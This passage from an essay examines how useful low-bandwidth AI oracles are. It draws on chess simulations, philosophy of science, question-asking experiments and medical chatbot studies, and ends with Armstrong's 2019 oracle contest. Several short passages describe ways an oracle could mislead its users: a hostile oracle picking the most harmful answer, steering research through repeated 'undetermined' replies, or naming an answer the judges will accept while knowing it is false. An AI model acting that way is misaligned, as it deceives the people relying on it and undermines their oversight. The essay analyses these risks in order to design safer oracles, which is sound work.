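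Keren (2026) measured something similar by simulation in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* Two copies of the engine Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, a little beyond beginner level, played each other. A helper running Stockfish at its maximum rating of 3190 could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Keren tested each way of timing the help over a million games. Without help, White scored about 0.51 because moving first is a small advantage.

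When the helper replaced one move at a random moment, White averaged 0.512, practically no improvement. Five moves at random moments raised the average to 0.585. One move at a well-chosen moment did better than all five. In the simpler of two timing methods, the helper stepped in when its move improved White's expected score by at least 0.205 over the moves White was likely to play, and White averaged 0.656. In the other, the helper compared the gain from acting now with the gain it could expect from waiting, and the average rose to 0.705. Two moves timed this second way raised it to 0.822.

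By the Elo formula, one well-timed move adds about 140 rating points, close to Anand's 150. The agreement is partly luck, because Anand was talking about strong human players, while Keren simulated weak engines, which hold on to an advantage better than people with the same rating. Keren's rough correction for this lowers the score to 0.63 and the gain to about 85 points.

The helper also conveyed much more than one bit. A game of forty moves with about thirty legal choices at each turn offers 1,200 ways to replace a single move, so choosing one takes just over 10 bits, about half to specify the move and half to specify the moment. A suggested move at a random moment gave almost no benefit. Nearly all of the gain came from suggesting moves at well-chosen moments, which the helper picked after examining every position with an engine far stronger than the player.

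Anand's cheat receives only one bit and must still notice that the position is critical, find the sacrifice and be able to play the attack that follows. ChessBase, a chess news site, recounted a relevant game when it reprinted McClain's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* (2012). Playing Anand at Las Palmas in 1996, Garry Kasparov agonised over his 20th move, trying to make a tempting pawn push work, and could not. Immediately after the game, which ended in a draw, his helpers told him that the push would have won. He had been considering the right move and needed only confirmation that it worked. He later said that a signal of "now!" would have been enough for him to work out the rest.

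In a letter printed with the same article, Regan describes a game that suggests the opposite. At the 1978 US Championship he blundered against Anatoly Lein, allowing a queen sacrifice that threatened immediate checkmate. Regan saw it at once, and people were running between the analysis room and the back of the hall to see whether Lein had played it. Lein thought for 25 minutes without noticing it and played another move, though he still won. A yes-or-no oracle would have confirmed the sacrifice, but only if Lein had thought to ask about it.

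These are two anecdotes about very strong players, and Keren did not test what happens when the weaker player chooses the moment. Such a player would probably do better than chance, since some positions are obviously difficult. But players also lose games through bad moves that look natural to them, and they would have no reason to use their one question there.

The user also has to be able to follow up on the answer. An engine assumes perfect play after the move it recommends, so its advice may lead a weaker player into a position they cannot handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, therefore trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of different strengths would play on. Their assistant recommends the move with the best expected result if the person then plays on without help.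 They measure the benefit of stepping in as Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), where V(*s*) is the player's expected result from position *s* without help and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected result after the assistant substitutes move *a*. This is Howard's comparison with a realistic user instead of an ideal one.

In simulations with few interventions, these moves helped players at every level more than Stockfish's own choices did. In an experiment with 20 people and 600 games, they significantly improved the results of weak and middling players and did about as well as Stockfish's choices for strong ones. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) also finds that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. Similarly, an oracle's users may lack the skill to carry out the best proposal on a list. A scoring rule based on what the users achieve, as in the funding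 example, gives the oracle a reason to account for this.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and a colleague (2021) proposed deliberately studying oracles this way. A player would receive advice from a much stronger program that may be trying to make the player lose. They suggest measuring how much message length matters and how valuable it is to be able to ask questions. They also suggest having the player commit to a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a move the oracle proposed, so that researchers could see directly how often an answer changed what the player did.

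## Candidate answers that nobody has thought of

A chess player can give an oracle a complete list of candidate moves, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal. Few other lists are complete. A doctor's list of causes contains only those that someone suspects, and a funder's list contains only the projects that someone proposed. If the right answer isn't on the list, the oracle has to choose a wrong one, even if it could have identified the right one.

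### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science know this weakness from a debate about human reasoning. People often believe a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. *Presume It Not*, by Novick and Scholl, divides this inference into three steps. Scientists think up hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and conclude that the top one is probably true. In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected that the ranking could be perfect and the conclusion still false, because the top hypothesis might be only the best of a bad lot. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which he co-wrote, restates the objection. People can choose only among the explanations they have come up with, so they need a separate reason to believe that the true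 one is among them.

A low-bandwidth oracle ranks hypotheses, but people still have to think them up. As Dellsén recounts in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen that anyone who can reliably find the best hypothesis in a set will generally have thought of the true one too. That may hold for a scientist who does both jobs, but it doesn't help when a brilliant machine does the ranking and ordinary people write the list. Jonah Schupbach replied instead that a form of inference is not at fault when people give it only false hypotheses. The same is true of an oracle, but its users still get a false answer.

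In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) allows people to infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which happens relatively late in an inquiry. Oracle users who followed this rule would have to explore the problem before consulting the oracle, so they could not use it at the start, when they know least.

Some lists of candidate answers are certain to include the true one. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that when two theorems of geometry contradict each other, one of them must be true. He contrasted this with two hypotheses about light, that it was a swarm of projectiles or a wave, and asked whether it could be something else. Modern physics describes light with quantum theory, which fits neither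 picture. An oracle that had to choose between the two older hypotheses would have misled its users with either answer.

### The theory Darwin did not think of

Van Fraassen did not show how often a list of candidates leaves out the true one. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, turned to the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fit the evidence, and that later scientists found radically different ones that the same evidence supported just as well. He concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

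One of his main cases is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868, Darwin proposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply and gather in the reproductive organs, then direct the growth of the offspring. On this hypothesis, children resemble their parents because they receive the parents' gemmules, and gemmules from parts of the body that have changed during life can pass those changes on. The hypothesis also explained why an ancestor's trait can reappear, since gemmules can stay dormant for generations, and why some animals regrow a lost limb, since gemmules collect at the wound.

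Darwin took for granted that the parent's body produces the features of the child's body. In modern genetics, both bodies develop from shared hereditary material, so the resemblance has a common cause. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to conceive of this kind of theory as a serious alternative, although the evidence of his day supported it just as well.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton came closer. He had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between breeds of rabbit, and Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, quotes his result of 88 offspring in 13 litters with no sign of a change in breed. Galton came to regard a person as merely a sample of the hereditary material, and in November 1875 he sent Darwin the proofs of an essay explaining this view. In *To Francis Galton*, Darwin replied that he could not fully grasp where they differed and did not think this was wholly his own fault. Galton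 began his answer the next day, *From Francis Galton*, with "Alas! alas!" and protested that he had taken great pains to be clear. Pearson records that Darwin wrote again to say that a clearer-headed member of his family had read the essay and was just as puzzled.

Suppose Darwin had asked an oracle that month which of the two theories was closer to the truth. A one-bit answer in Galton's favour would have given Darwin a strong reason to reread the essay. In 1868, no choice from the list could have helped him this way, because Galton had not yet written his theory.

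Galton's theory was also wrong, in ways he failed to imagine. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises what Stanford thinks Galton missed. He did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on others, or that hereditary material might encode an organ without turning into it. August Weismann, the third scientist in Stanford's study, did not conceive of a way for specialised cells to keep complete copies of the hereditary information. An oracle that chose among the theories of each decade might have picked a better one each time, but all of its choices would have been false.

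### How far the history generalises

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that Stanford had shown the limits of individual scientists, while science is the work of a community. Stanford's three main cases cover only about 25 years, other scientists soon found the missing alternatives, and the community is far larger now. Stanford answered in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that modern science has become more conservative because researchers depend on their peers for jobs and grants. He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious medical studies more highly when the studies supported conventional treatments, even though the evidence was equally strong.

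If he is right, a funder's list of a million proposals is less varied than it looks, because applicants leave out ideas they expect reviewers to reject. An oracle could help, because a funder who lets it choose can also invite strange proposals, which no longer have to get past a committee.

Ruhmkorff's own objection is that Stanford studied only theories that scientists later discarded, so his sample could not reveal a theory without an unconceived rival. The history supports the claim that when scientists discard a theory, its replacement is usually one that nobody had conceived when they first accepted the old theory, and seldom one that they had considered and rejected. It doesn't show that every current theory has an unconceived rival.

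The narrower claim still suggests that scientists are better at comparing theories than at thinking them up. That makes a low-bandwidth oracle less useful, because it only does the comparing for them.

Novick and Scholl dispute the Darwin case itself. Darwin may have been privately convinced of pangenesis, but other biologists were not. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but he called it "hypothetical throughout". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino counted four unknowns in it, beginning with whether gemmules existed. Both wanted evidence for gemmules beyond the fact that they would explain heredity.

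Their standard suggests that "Do gemmules exist?" is a better question for an oracle than "Which of these theories is the best explanation?", because it always has a true answer and the other may not. An honest "no" would have ruled out pangenesis without anyone having to invent a rival theory, though nobody would have learned about genes from it.

### Two ways of being stuck

In the 1960s, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger distinguished two predicaments a person can be in with a question. In a p-predicament, the person believes that the question has a right answer but sees a decisive objection to every answer they can think of. In a b-predicament, the question has a right answer that the person cannot conceive of.

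A low-bandwidth oracle can do a lot for someone in a p-predicament if one of their objections to the answers they have considered is mistaken. The person should list all the answers they have rejected. If the oracle picks one, they learn that their objection to it must be faulty and can re-examine it. People tend to leave answers they consider refuted off their lists, but here those are the most valuable ones to include.

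The oracle can do much less for someone in a b-predicament. It cannot name an answer that the person is unable to write down. Even if somebody else writes the answer down, the person may not understand it, as Darwin's trouble with Galton's essay shows.

A person cannot easily tell the two situations apart, because in both, every answer they think of may seem wrong. It would help to have the oracle choose from a list of the rejected answers and "none of the above". If the oracle picks a rejected answer, the person's objection to that answer was mistaken. If it picks "none of the above", the person needs a new idea, which they may still be able to come up with themselves.

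A person can also be in a b-predicament without feeling stuck. Darwin had an answer in 1868 and was pleased with it. Someone in that position has little reason to consult an oracle, and if they do, they may offer it a list of only variations on their favoured theory.

### Questions that assume something false

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom before his work with O'Rourke, uses the old trick question "have you stopped beating your wife?" to show how a forced yes or no can mislead. A man who has never beaten his wife has no good reply, because "yes" implies that he used to and "no" implies that he still does.

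The trick is closely related to the problem of missing answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists identify a question with the set of its possible answers. On this view, anyone who asks an oracle to choose from a list assumes that some answer on the list is true. If a doctor lists four possible causes of a disease and the real cause is a fifth, the doctor's question has a false presupposition, which is harder to spot than the one in the question about the wife.

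Galton's rabbit experiment, for example, in effect tested whether gemmules live in the blood, and the result was no. Darwin replied in *Nature* that he had never said they did. The "no" was correct, but a reader could accept it and go on looking for gemmules somewhere else. An oracle that had to answer the same question would also have left the false belief in gemmules in place, without saying anything untrue.

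People can avoid this by asking about the assumption first, but they will do so only if they doubt it. The most damaging assumptions are often ones that nobody thinks to doubt.

### Letting the oracle decline to choose

The obvious remedy is to add an option such as "none of the above" or "undetermined". "None of the above" means that every listed answer is false. "Undetermined" could mean that the list lacks the right answer, so people need new candidates; that the question assumes something false, so they need a new question; or that the evidence does not settle the matter, so they need more experiments. Giving the oracle a separate option for each of these three cases lengthens a list of four answers to seven, which raises the bits needed to select one from 2 to only about 2.8.

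An oracle that chose "none of the above" would give evidence that a rival theory exists before anyone could say what it was. Such evidence is missing from the debate over Stanford's argument. Philip Kitcher responded to worries about rival theories that nobody has produced by saying "give us a rival explanation", and then he would consider whether it was a serious threat.

The scoring rule has to make "none of the above" worth choosing. Dellsén discusses someone who comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains the scene, while "nobody broke in" explains nothing, even if true. An oracle rewarded for good explanations would therefore never choose "none of the above". The rule must reward truth instead, and then someone has to establish that every item on the list is false.

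"Undetermined" is even harder to check, because people cannot easily show that an oracle could have answered. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an oracle could steer research by giving this answer repeatedly. If researchers asked the oracle about twenty lines of work and dropped each one that got an "undetermined", it could choose which projects survive from about a million possible combinations, although each answer would look harmless. An oracle that cared only about the current episode would have no motive to do this.

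Beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart, shows how much these details matter. Its cause is a lack of vitamin B1, which milling removes from rice. Suppose doctors in the early 1880s, before anyone had thought of vitamins, ask an oracle to choose among four possible causes: a bacterium, a poison in white rice, too little protein, and foul air.

When the true cause is missing from the four candidate answers, an oracle that must pick one and is rewarded only for the true cause earns nothing whichever it picks. A hostile oracle could therefore name the most harmful answer without losing any reward.

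If the doctors reward the oracle for the number of patients who recover within a year, it should choose a false cause that leads to a good treatment, such as "too little protein." Takaki Kanehiro, a Japanese naval doctor, believed this theory and nearly eliminated beriberi from the fleet in the 1880s by adding foods such as meat and barley to the rations. These foods happened to supply the missing vitamin. The doctors' patients would recover too, but researchers who trusted the answer would spend their time studying protein. Defenders of science often point out that discarded theories got something right. Stanford replies, according to Ruhmkorff, that people need a way to tell in advance which parts of a theory will last, and the doctors would have no way to tell.

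Now suppose the list includes "none of the above". If the doctors had given a bacterium a 40% chance of being the cause and something unlisted a 10% chance, "a bacterium" would carry 1.3 bits and "none of the above" 3.3. But the more informative answer doesn't identify a treatment. A doctor who took it as a reason to stop serving barley would do more harm than one who believed the false theory about protein. Howard's formula, which assumes ideal users, leaves out such mistakes.

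A further problem is that the judges have never heard of vitamins either. Suppose the oracle scores 1 for naming a cause that the judges accept after a year, and 0.3 whenever it answers "none of the above". If there is a 40% chance that they will accept the bacterium, the oracle will name it even if it knows the bacterium is not the cause. Raising the 0.3 to 0.5 would fix this case, but the oracle would then also answer "none of the above" when the true cause was on the list and the judges had less than an even chance of recognising it.

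Doctors who do hear "none of the above" can stop testing the four suspects and ask a broader question, such as whether the cause lies in the patients' diet. They could ask this without having the idea of a vitamin, and a "yes" would be true and useful, but they would still have to come up with that idea themselves. In Java in the 1890s, the Dutch doctor Christiaan Eijkman found that chickens developed a similar illness on polished rice and recovered on unpolished rice. He concluded that the grain contained a poison and the bran an antidote. In 1901 his successor, Gerrit Grijns, suggested that polished rice lacked something the body needs.

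## Whether people can ask well about what they do not understand

Doctors who had never heard of vitamins could still have asked an oracle whether the cause of beriberi lay in the diet. An argument in Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC, would rule out even this. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing at all what it is, or recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as the dilemma that people cannot inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

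Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth and only has to remember it. To demonstrate, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says 4 feet, which would give four times the area, then 3 feet, which would give 9 square feet instead of 8, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the first square, and the boy agrees that it is the side of the doubled square.

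The standard reply to Meno, which does not depend on past lives, is that people can know something in part, and that this is enough to begin an inquiry. The boy knew what a square was and could tell when one was twice as big as another. With a yes-or-no oracle, he could have started from a range of 2 to 4 feet, asked whether the side was longer than 3 feet, and kept halving the range. Ten answers would have given him the length to within 0.002 feet, but he would not have learned that it was the diagonal of the original square unless he had thought to ask. In Plato's scene, Socrates, who already knows the answer, asks the questions, and a low-bandwidth oracle cannot do that.

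If partial knowledge is enough, it matters how much of it a good question takes. Psychologists have studied this in experiments since the 1970s.

### Beginners with a difficult manual

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, followed up an observation from a computing seminar for beginners, where the beginners asked few questions and the experts asked many. They predicted that people ask the most questions when the material is new to them but within their reach.

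They recruited 60 students who knew nothing about computers or text editors and divided them into four groups of 15. Two groups first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a simple text editor. Every student then read a manual for a different editor, NED, one or two sentences at a time, and asked any questions aloud, but nobody answered them. One trained group and one untrained group read an easy manual, which used plain language and began with concrete examples. The other two read a hard manual, which was written for experienced users and began with abstract concepts.

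With the easy manual, untrained students asked 20.9 questions on average and trained students asked 6.5. With the hard manual, untrained students asked 16.2 and trained students asked 19.1.

The result for the hard manual is weaker than it looks. The standard deviation in both groups was about 10, so a gap of three questions could easily be due to chance. Miyake and Norman found a significant difference after adjusting for each student's talkativeness, estimated from how many questions the student asked about an unfamiliar board game. By that measure, the trained students asked nearly 50% more questions than the untrained ones.

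The untrained students did ask questions, which the experiment counted but did not grade. One example Miyake and Norman give is "Is NED a person?" A yes-or-no oracle could answer that correctly without helping the student much.

That example contains a guess, as every yes-or-no question must. With the hard manual, untrained and trained students asked similar numbers of questions containing a guess (7.5 and 7.2). Beginners could therefore have asked a yes-or-no oracle about as many questions as trained students, though perhaps with worse guesses.

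The training took less than an hour and covered a different editor, so a little background may help a lot. But the students had a teacher who already understood text editors, and people with a research problem that nobody understands have no one to teach them about it first.

In van der Meij (1990), *Question asking*, fifth graders had to give the meanings of words and could ask a specific question, a global question or nothing. In one study, some pupils selected questions and others had to produce their own. When they had to produce them, pupils with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. Van der Meij also found that pupils asked many more questions if they first had to give a provisional answer. Oracle users could easily do the same by writing down their best guess before the question.

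### Good questions in a game of Battleship

The quality of a question is easier to measure in a game, where researchers can work out every possible state. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) used a one-player version of Battleship with three ships hidden on a grid of 36 squares. Each ship is 2 to 4 squares long and lies horizontally or vertically, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. Players saw a board with 6 or 12 squares uncovered and could ask one question in ordinary English, as if to an oracle that knew the whole board and always answered honestly.

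The answer had to be a single piece of information, such as a word, a number or a coordinate. Without this rule, players could have asked where all the ships were. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), which presents a two-player version of the game, calls such questions "game-breaking". Users of a low-bandwidth oracle face a similar rule, and it is the main reason they need skill at asking. If answers could be any length, users would often do well with a question that took little thought.

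Rothe and colleagues scored each question by its expected information gain,

EIG(*x*) = Σ P(*d*) · [H(before) − H(after *d*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *d* to question *x*, and H is the player's uncertainty in bits about which arrangement is the true one. A yes-or-no question scores at most 1. A question with many possible answers can score more.

In the first experiment, 40 people wrote a question for each of 18 boards, and 605 of the 720 questions were usable. Only 3% of the questions asked for something the player could have worked out from the board. The questions also suited their boards, since they were less informative on average when the researchers randomly reassigned them to other boards.

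Few of the questions were excellent, however. People most often asked how long a particular ship was, which came up 185 times. On every board, the most common level of quality was well below that of the best question. The correlation between how often people asked a question and how informative it was was only 0.16. On one board, though, four people asked a question the researchers had not thought of, which was where the top left part of the purple ship was. The answer gives the ship's position and may also reveal its length and direction.

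In the second experiment, 45 other people ranked six of these questions for each board. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with expected information gain. How often the first group had asked the same six questions had a correlation of −0.04 with expected information gain. In a third experiment, 41 people ranked the questions, received an answer to their top choice and could earn money by guessing the colours of the remaining squares. The correlation between rankings and expected information gain was 0.87.

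People also ranked the questions by how useful the answers would be. Asking how many squares the ships cover in total is informative, but it barely helps a player to colour in the board. Rothe and colleagues therefore calculated how many colouring mistakes each question would be expected to prevent. This measure predicted people's choices better than information gain did for 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third. It is close to Howard's way of valuing information, and people seem to apply it without being taught.

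The two correlations probably exaggerate the gap between producing good questions and recognising them. The figure of 0.89 describes the average ranking of 45 people, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out, so a single person would do worse. The researchers also picked six questions that differed widely in quality and popularity, which made them easier to rank. The people who wrote questions earned 20 cents for any valid one, regardless of its quality. Rothe and colleagues reply that unmotivated people would have ranked the questions badly too, but ranking six questions takes much less effort than inventing a clever one. Somebody with a single question for a powerful oracle would presumably think longer.

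Limiting players to yes-or-no questions would also have narrowed the gap. The best Battleship questions had many possible answers and scored several bits, but the best yes-or-no question would score 1 bit. An ordinary question such as "Is the red ship horizontal?" would score nearly as much for a player who had no idea which way the ship lay.

People do better still in simpler tasks. In the earlier laboratory studies that Rothe and colleagues review, people usually had to distinguish between about 20 possibilities at most, and often chose from a ready-made list of queries. In a 2016 study by Ruggeri and colleagues, adults asked their own yes-or-no questions to identify a category, and their first question was on average very close to the best possible one. When players in a 2012 Battleship study could only uncover squares, their choices fitted information gain better than they fitted the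 expected savings in mistakes. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis later found that people also consider new goals and earlier answers when judging which question to ask next.

Oracle users who already have a complete list of candidates are in a similar position to the people in these simpler tasks, and can probably split the list sensibly without help. Battleship is harder because nobody can picture 1.6 million arrangements, but players still know from the rules what kinds of thing might be under each square. Darwin did not know the rules of heredity when he was trying to explain it. Battleship measures how hard it is to find a good question when the possibilities are known, so it probably makes asking look easier than it is in research.

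### Members of the public using medical chatbots

Patients also lack the rules, although doctors know many of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025; *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use language models to make medical decisions.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the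 internet or relied on what they knew.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the full text of a scenario, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models working alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

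Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant listed one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

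On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more afterwards. More than half of the loss came after the user had received a useful suggestion.

Part of the earlier loss happened because users left out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the first message lacked some of what the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. But the models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words and received opposite advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one volunteer wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other user was correctly told to seek emergency care.

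The later loss happened because users could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The people who ranked Battleship questions were much better at recognising a good option, probably because they understood the game. The patients did not understand disease nearly as well. Meno asked how people would recognise what they were looking for, and recognition also seems to require partial knowledge.

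### What a few-bit oracle would change for a patient

Several participants asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", and Bean and colleagues note that this constrained the models' replies. Users of a yes-or-no oracle could ask only closed questions. If the oracle correctly answered "no", the student with a headache at the cinema would have no idea what to ask next.

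A much better question for a low-bandwidth oracle in this experiment is which of the five courses of action the patient should choose. The options range from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and the answer needs only 2.3 selection bits. The patient can ask this without knowing the name of any disease. This is some evidence against the premise that people ask badly wherever they lack understanding, since patients who understand their options can ask well about an illness they do not understand. But the question works here because doctors have already sorted the options into five, and scientists seldom have such a list of things to try next.

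A low-bandwidth oracle would also change how information gets lost. Only its answers are limited, so a patient could submit a complete medical record with the question. The record could supply details the patient did not think worth mentioning, but the oracle could not ask about anything missing from it. A single answer is harder to overlook than one of several suggestions in a long chat, but it comes without reasons, and people who ignored correct advice from a chatbot may also ignore a bare "call an ambulance".

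The format of a question may also affect how well a model answers it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly attributes health chatbots' errors in judging the urgency of cases to the format of the tests. Forcing an oracle to choose from a short list might therefore make it less accurate, though a much more capable oracle might not have this weakness.

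Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out scenarios that involved common conditions. Real patients can notice new symptoms and have more at stake, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The models are also more than two years old. Better models might reduce the loss by misinterpreting fewer messages, but users would still have to decide what to tell them.

### When the expert asks the questions

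Like Socrates with the boy, doctors ask about a patient's symptoms rather than relying on the patient to ask the right question. Their questions have to close what *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap" between a patient's first words and a question that a model can answer well. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

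*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes 15 people who asked chatbots about their health. Seven were unsure of details such as when their symptoms had started, and six realised halfway through that they had left something out. Some gave up looking for the right wording and told the chatbot to ask them for the information it needed. When it replied with an overwhelming list of questions, they told it to ask one at a time.

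Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that does this without prompting. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it as more helpful and more relevant to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings don't show whether the conversations led to the right diagnosis.

Researchers have mostly tested newer models' diagnoses on simulated patients. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly when it received all the intake information at once, but 29.4% when it had to hold a conversation. GPT-5.4, by contrast, did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation. Models seem to differ much more in interviewing skill than in medical knowledge, although the two settings also presented the information differently.

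*Hx2Dx* (2026) tests questioning and diagnosis separately. The researchers took the conversations of the best interviewer, a model called GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its conclusions, and had every model diagnose the patients from the transcripts. Models that had diagnosed only one case in five through their own questioning came within a few percentage points of the strongest model, so their earlier failures were due to poor questioning rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Even with these transcripts, each model scored 9.9 to 27.6 points lower than it did with the complete case, so the best interviewer had probably missed relevant information too.

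These results suggest that better questions would help patients, but simulated patients are a poor guide to real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they were no more likely to do well on the scenarios that people handled well than on the others.

Larger trials with people have begun. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, with 6,360 participants, finished in July 2025, but its registry entry lists no results. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, sponsored by a university in Lahore, was still recruiting in 2026. It compares an ordinary chatbot with a structured one designed to stop users from leaving out symptoms and misreading advice, the two failures that Bean and colleagues identified.

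### Writing questions and choosing among them

A low-bandwidth oracle cannot interview its users, but people can give it a question menu, a fixed set of human-written questions from which the oracle may pick one to be asked. The menu separates writing a question from choosing it, which suits people's abilities because the Battleship players found it much harder to think of the best questions than to recognise them.

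A group can write a better menu of questions than any of its members. The 40 Battleship players produced 139 different questions, including some excellent ones that most of them missed. Only four, for example, thought to ask for the top left part of the purple ship. If one person in ten would think of a question that good, a group of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one such person. This assumes that people think independently, so a group of colleagues with the same training would need to be larger.

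People can also write much of a menu of questions in advance. The 139 questions follow 35 patterns, such as "Is the [colour] ship horizontal?", which can be used on any board. Somebody still has to pick a question that fits the board, because the same questions were less useful when the researchers moved them to other boards.

Users who understand the subject could choose the question themselves. Van der Meij's results with pupils suggest that even people who know little ask more specific questions when they can select them. But participants in Bean and colleagues' study chose badly among diagnoses, and people may be just as bad at choosing among questions about a disease they have never studied. That is a reason to let the oracle choose, although the question it chooses would also convey information.

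In a field with good statistics, a simple program could choose the questions instead. *CLIMB* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 with a decision tree on simulated patients who may have two diseases at once. Both select questions from the same menu, and the tree always picks the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 asked more questions and got less information from each. People can inspect such a tree, and it has no motive to mislead them. But to build one, they need to know how likely each answer is under each diagnosis, and they seldom know the equivalent probabilities for a problem that nobody understands.

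People can't choose a good question from a list that doesn't contain one. On one of the 18 Battleship boards, none of the 40 players had written a high-quality question, so the list for the second experiment lacked one too. For that board, the correlation between people's rankings and the questions' quality fell to 0.11, perhaps because the questions differed so little in quality.

A menu therefore helps most when one person has missed something that others would have seen. When Lein overlooked his queen sacrifice against Regan, any spectator could have put it on a menu for him.

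## The questions people proposed in a 2019 contest

Researchers chose the problems for the Battleship players and the people testing chatbots. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions to ask an oracle and let people choose the problem themselves, so his contest is the closest thing to a direct test of how well people can use one.

The contest offered $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle, $350 for the best question for a counterfactual oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People posted their entries as comments under *Contest* between 31 July and 31 August 2019, and anyone could criticise them. After reading some early entries, Armstrong added a requirement that each entry say how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome by the end of it.

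Armstrong posted some sample entries, which he said were well formatted but not necessarily good. One asks which of a thousand companies will gain the most value over the week, but bases the reward on how the companies rank at the end of the month. Since the reward helps define the question, the oracle would name the best company for the month, and an investor who sold after a week might lose money on a correct answer.

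### What the entries left out

The comments under *Contest* contain 33 proposals for a low-bandwidth oracle. This count treats each batch of one-line questions as a single proposal and leaves out Armstrong's samples, late suggestions and general methods. Seventeen proposals include both a list of candidate answers and some kind of scoring rule. Seven include a list, often just yes and no, but no scoring rule. The other nine have no list. A few cases are borderline, and counting every one-line question separately would reduce the share of proposals with both a list and a scoring rule from about half to about a third. Only three of the 17 suggest a definite length for the episode: a month, three months and eight years.

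One person posted twelve questions at once, including "Which global risk is neglected?", "How to win this prise?" and "What is the most important question which should I ask?" Armstrong replied that none of them would work with a low-bandwidth oracle, because "you need a list of answers". He added that they would be highly dangerous to ask an oracle with unrestricted output.

Some of these questions would be easy to repair. To find out how to win the prize, someone could list all the entries, ask which one will win, and reward the oracle if Armstrong picks it. The question about neglected risks is harder to repair. Anyone can list a hundred global risks, but events within a year are unlikely to show which of them deserved more attention.

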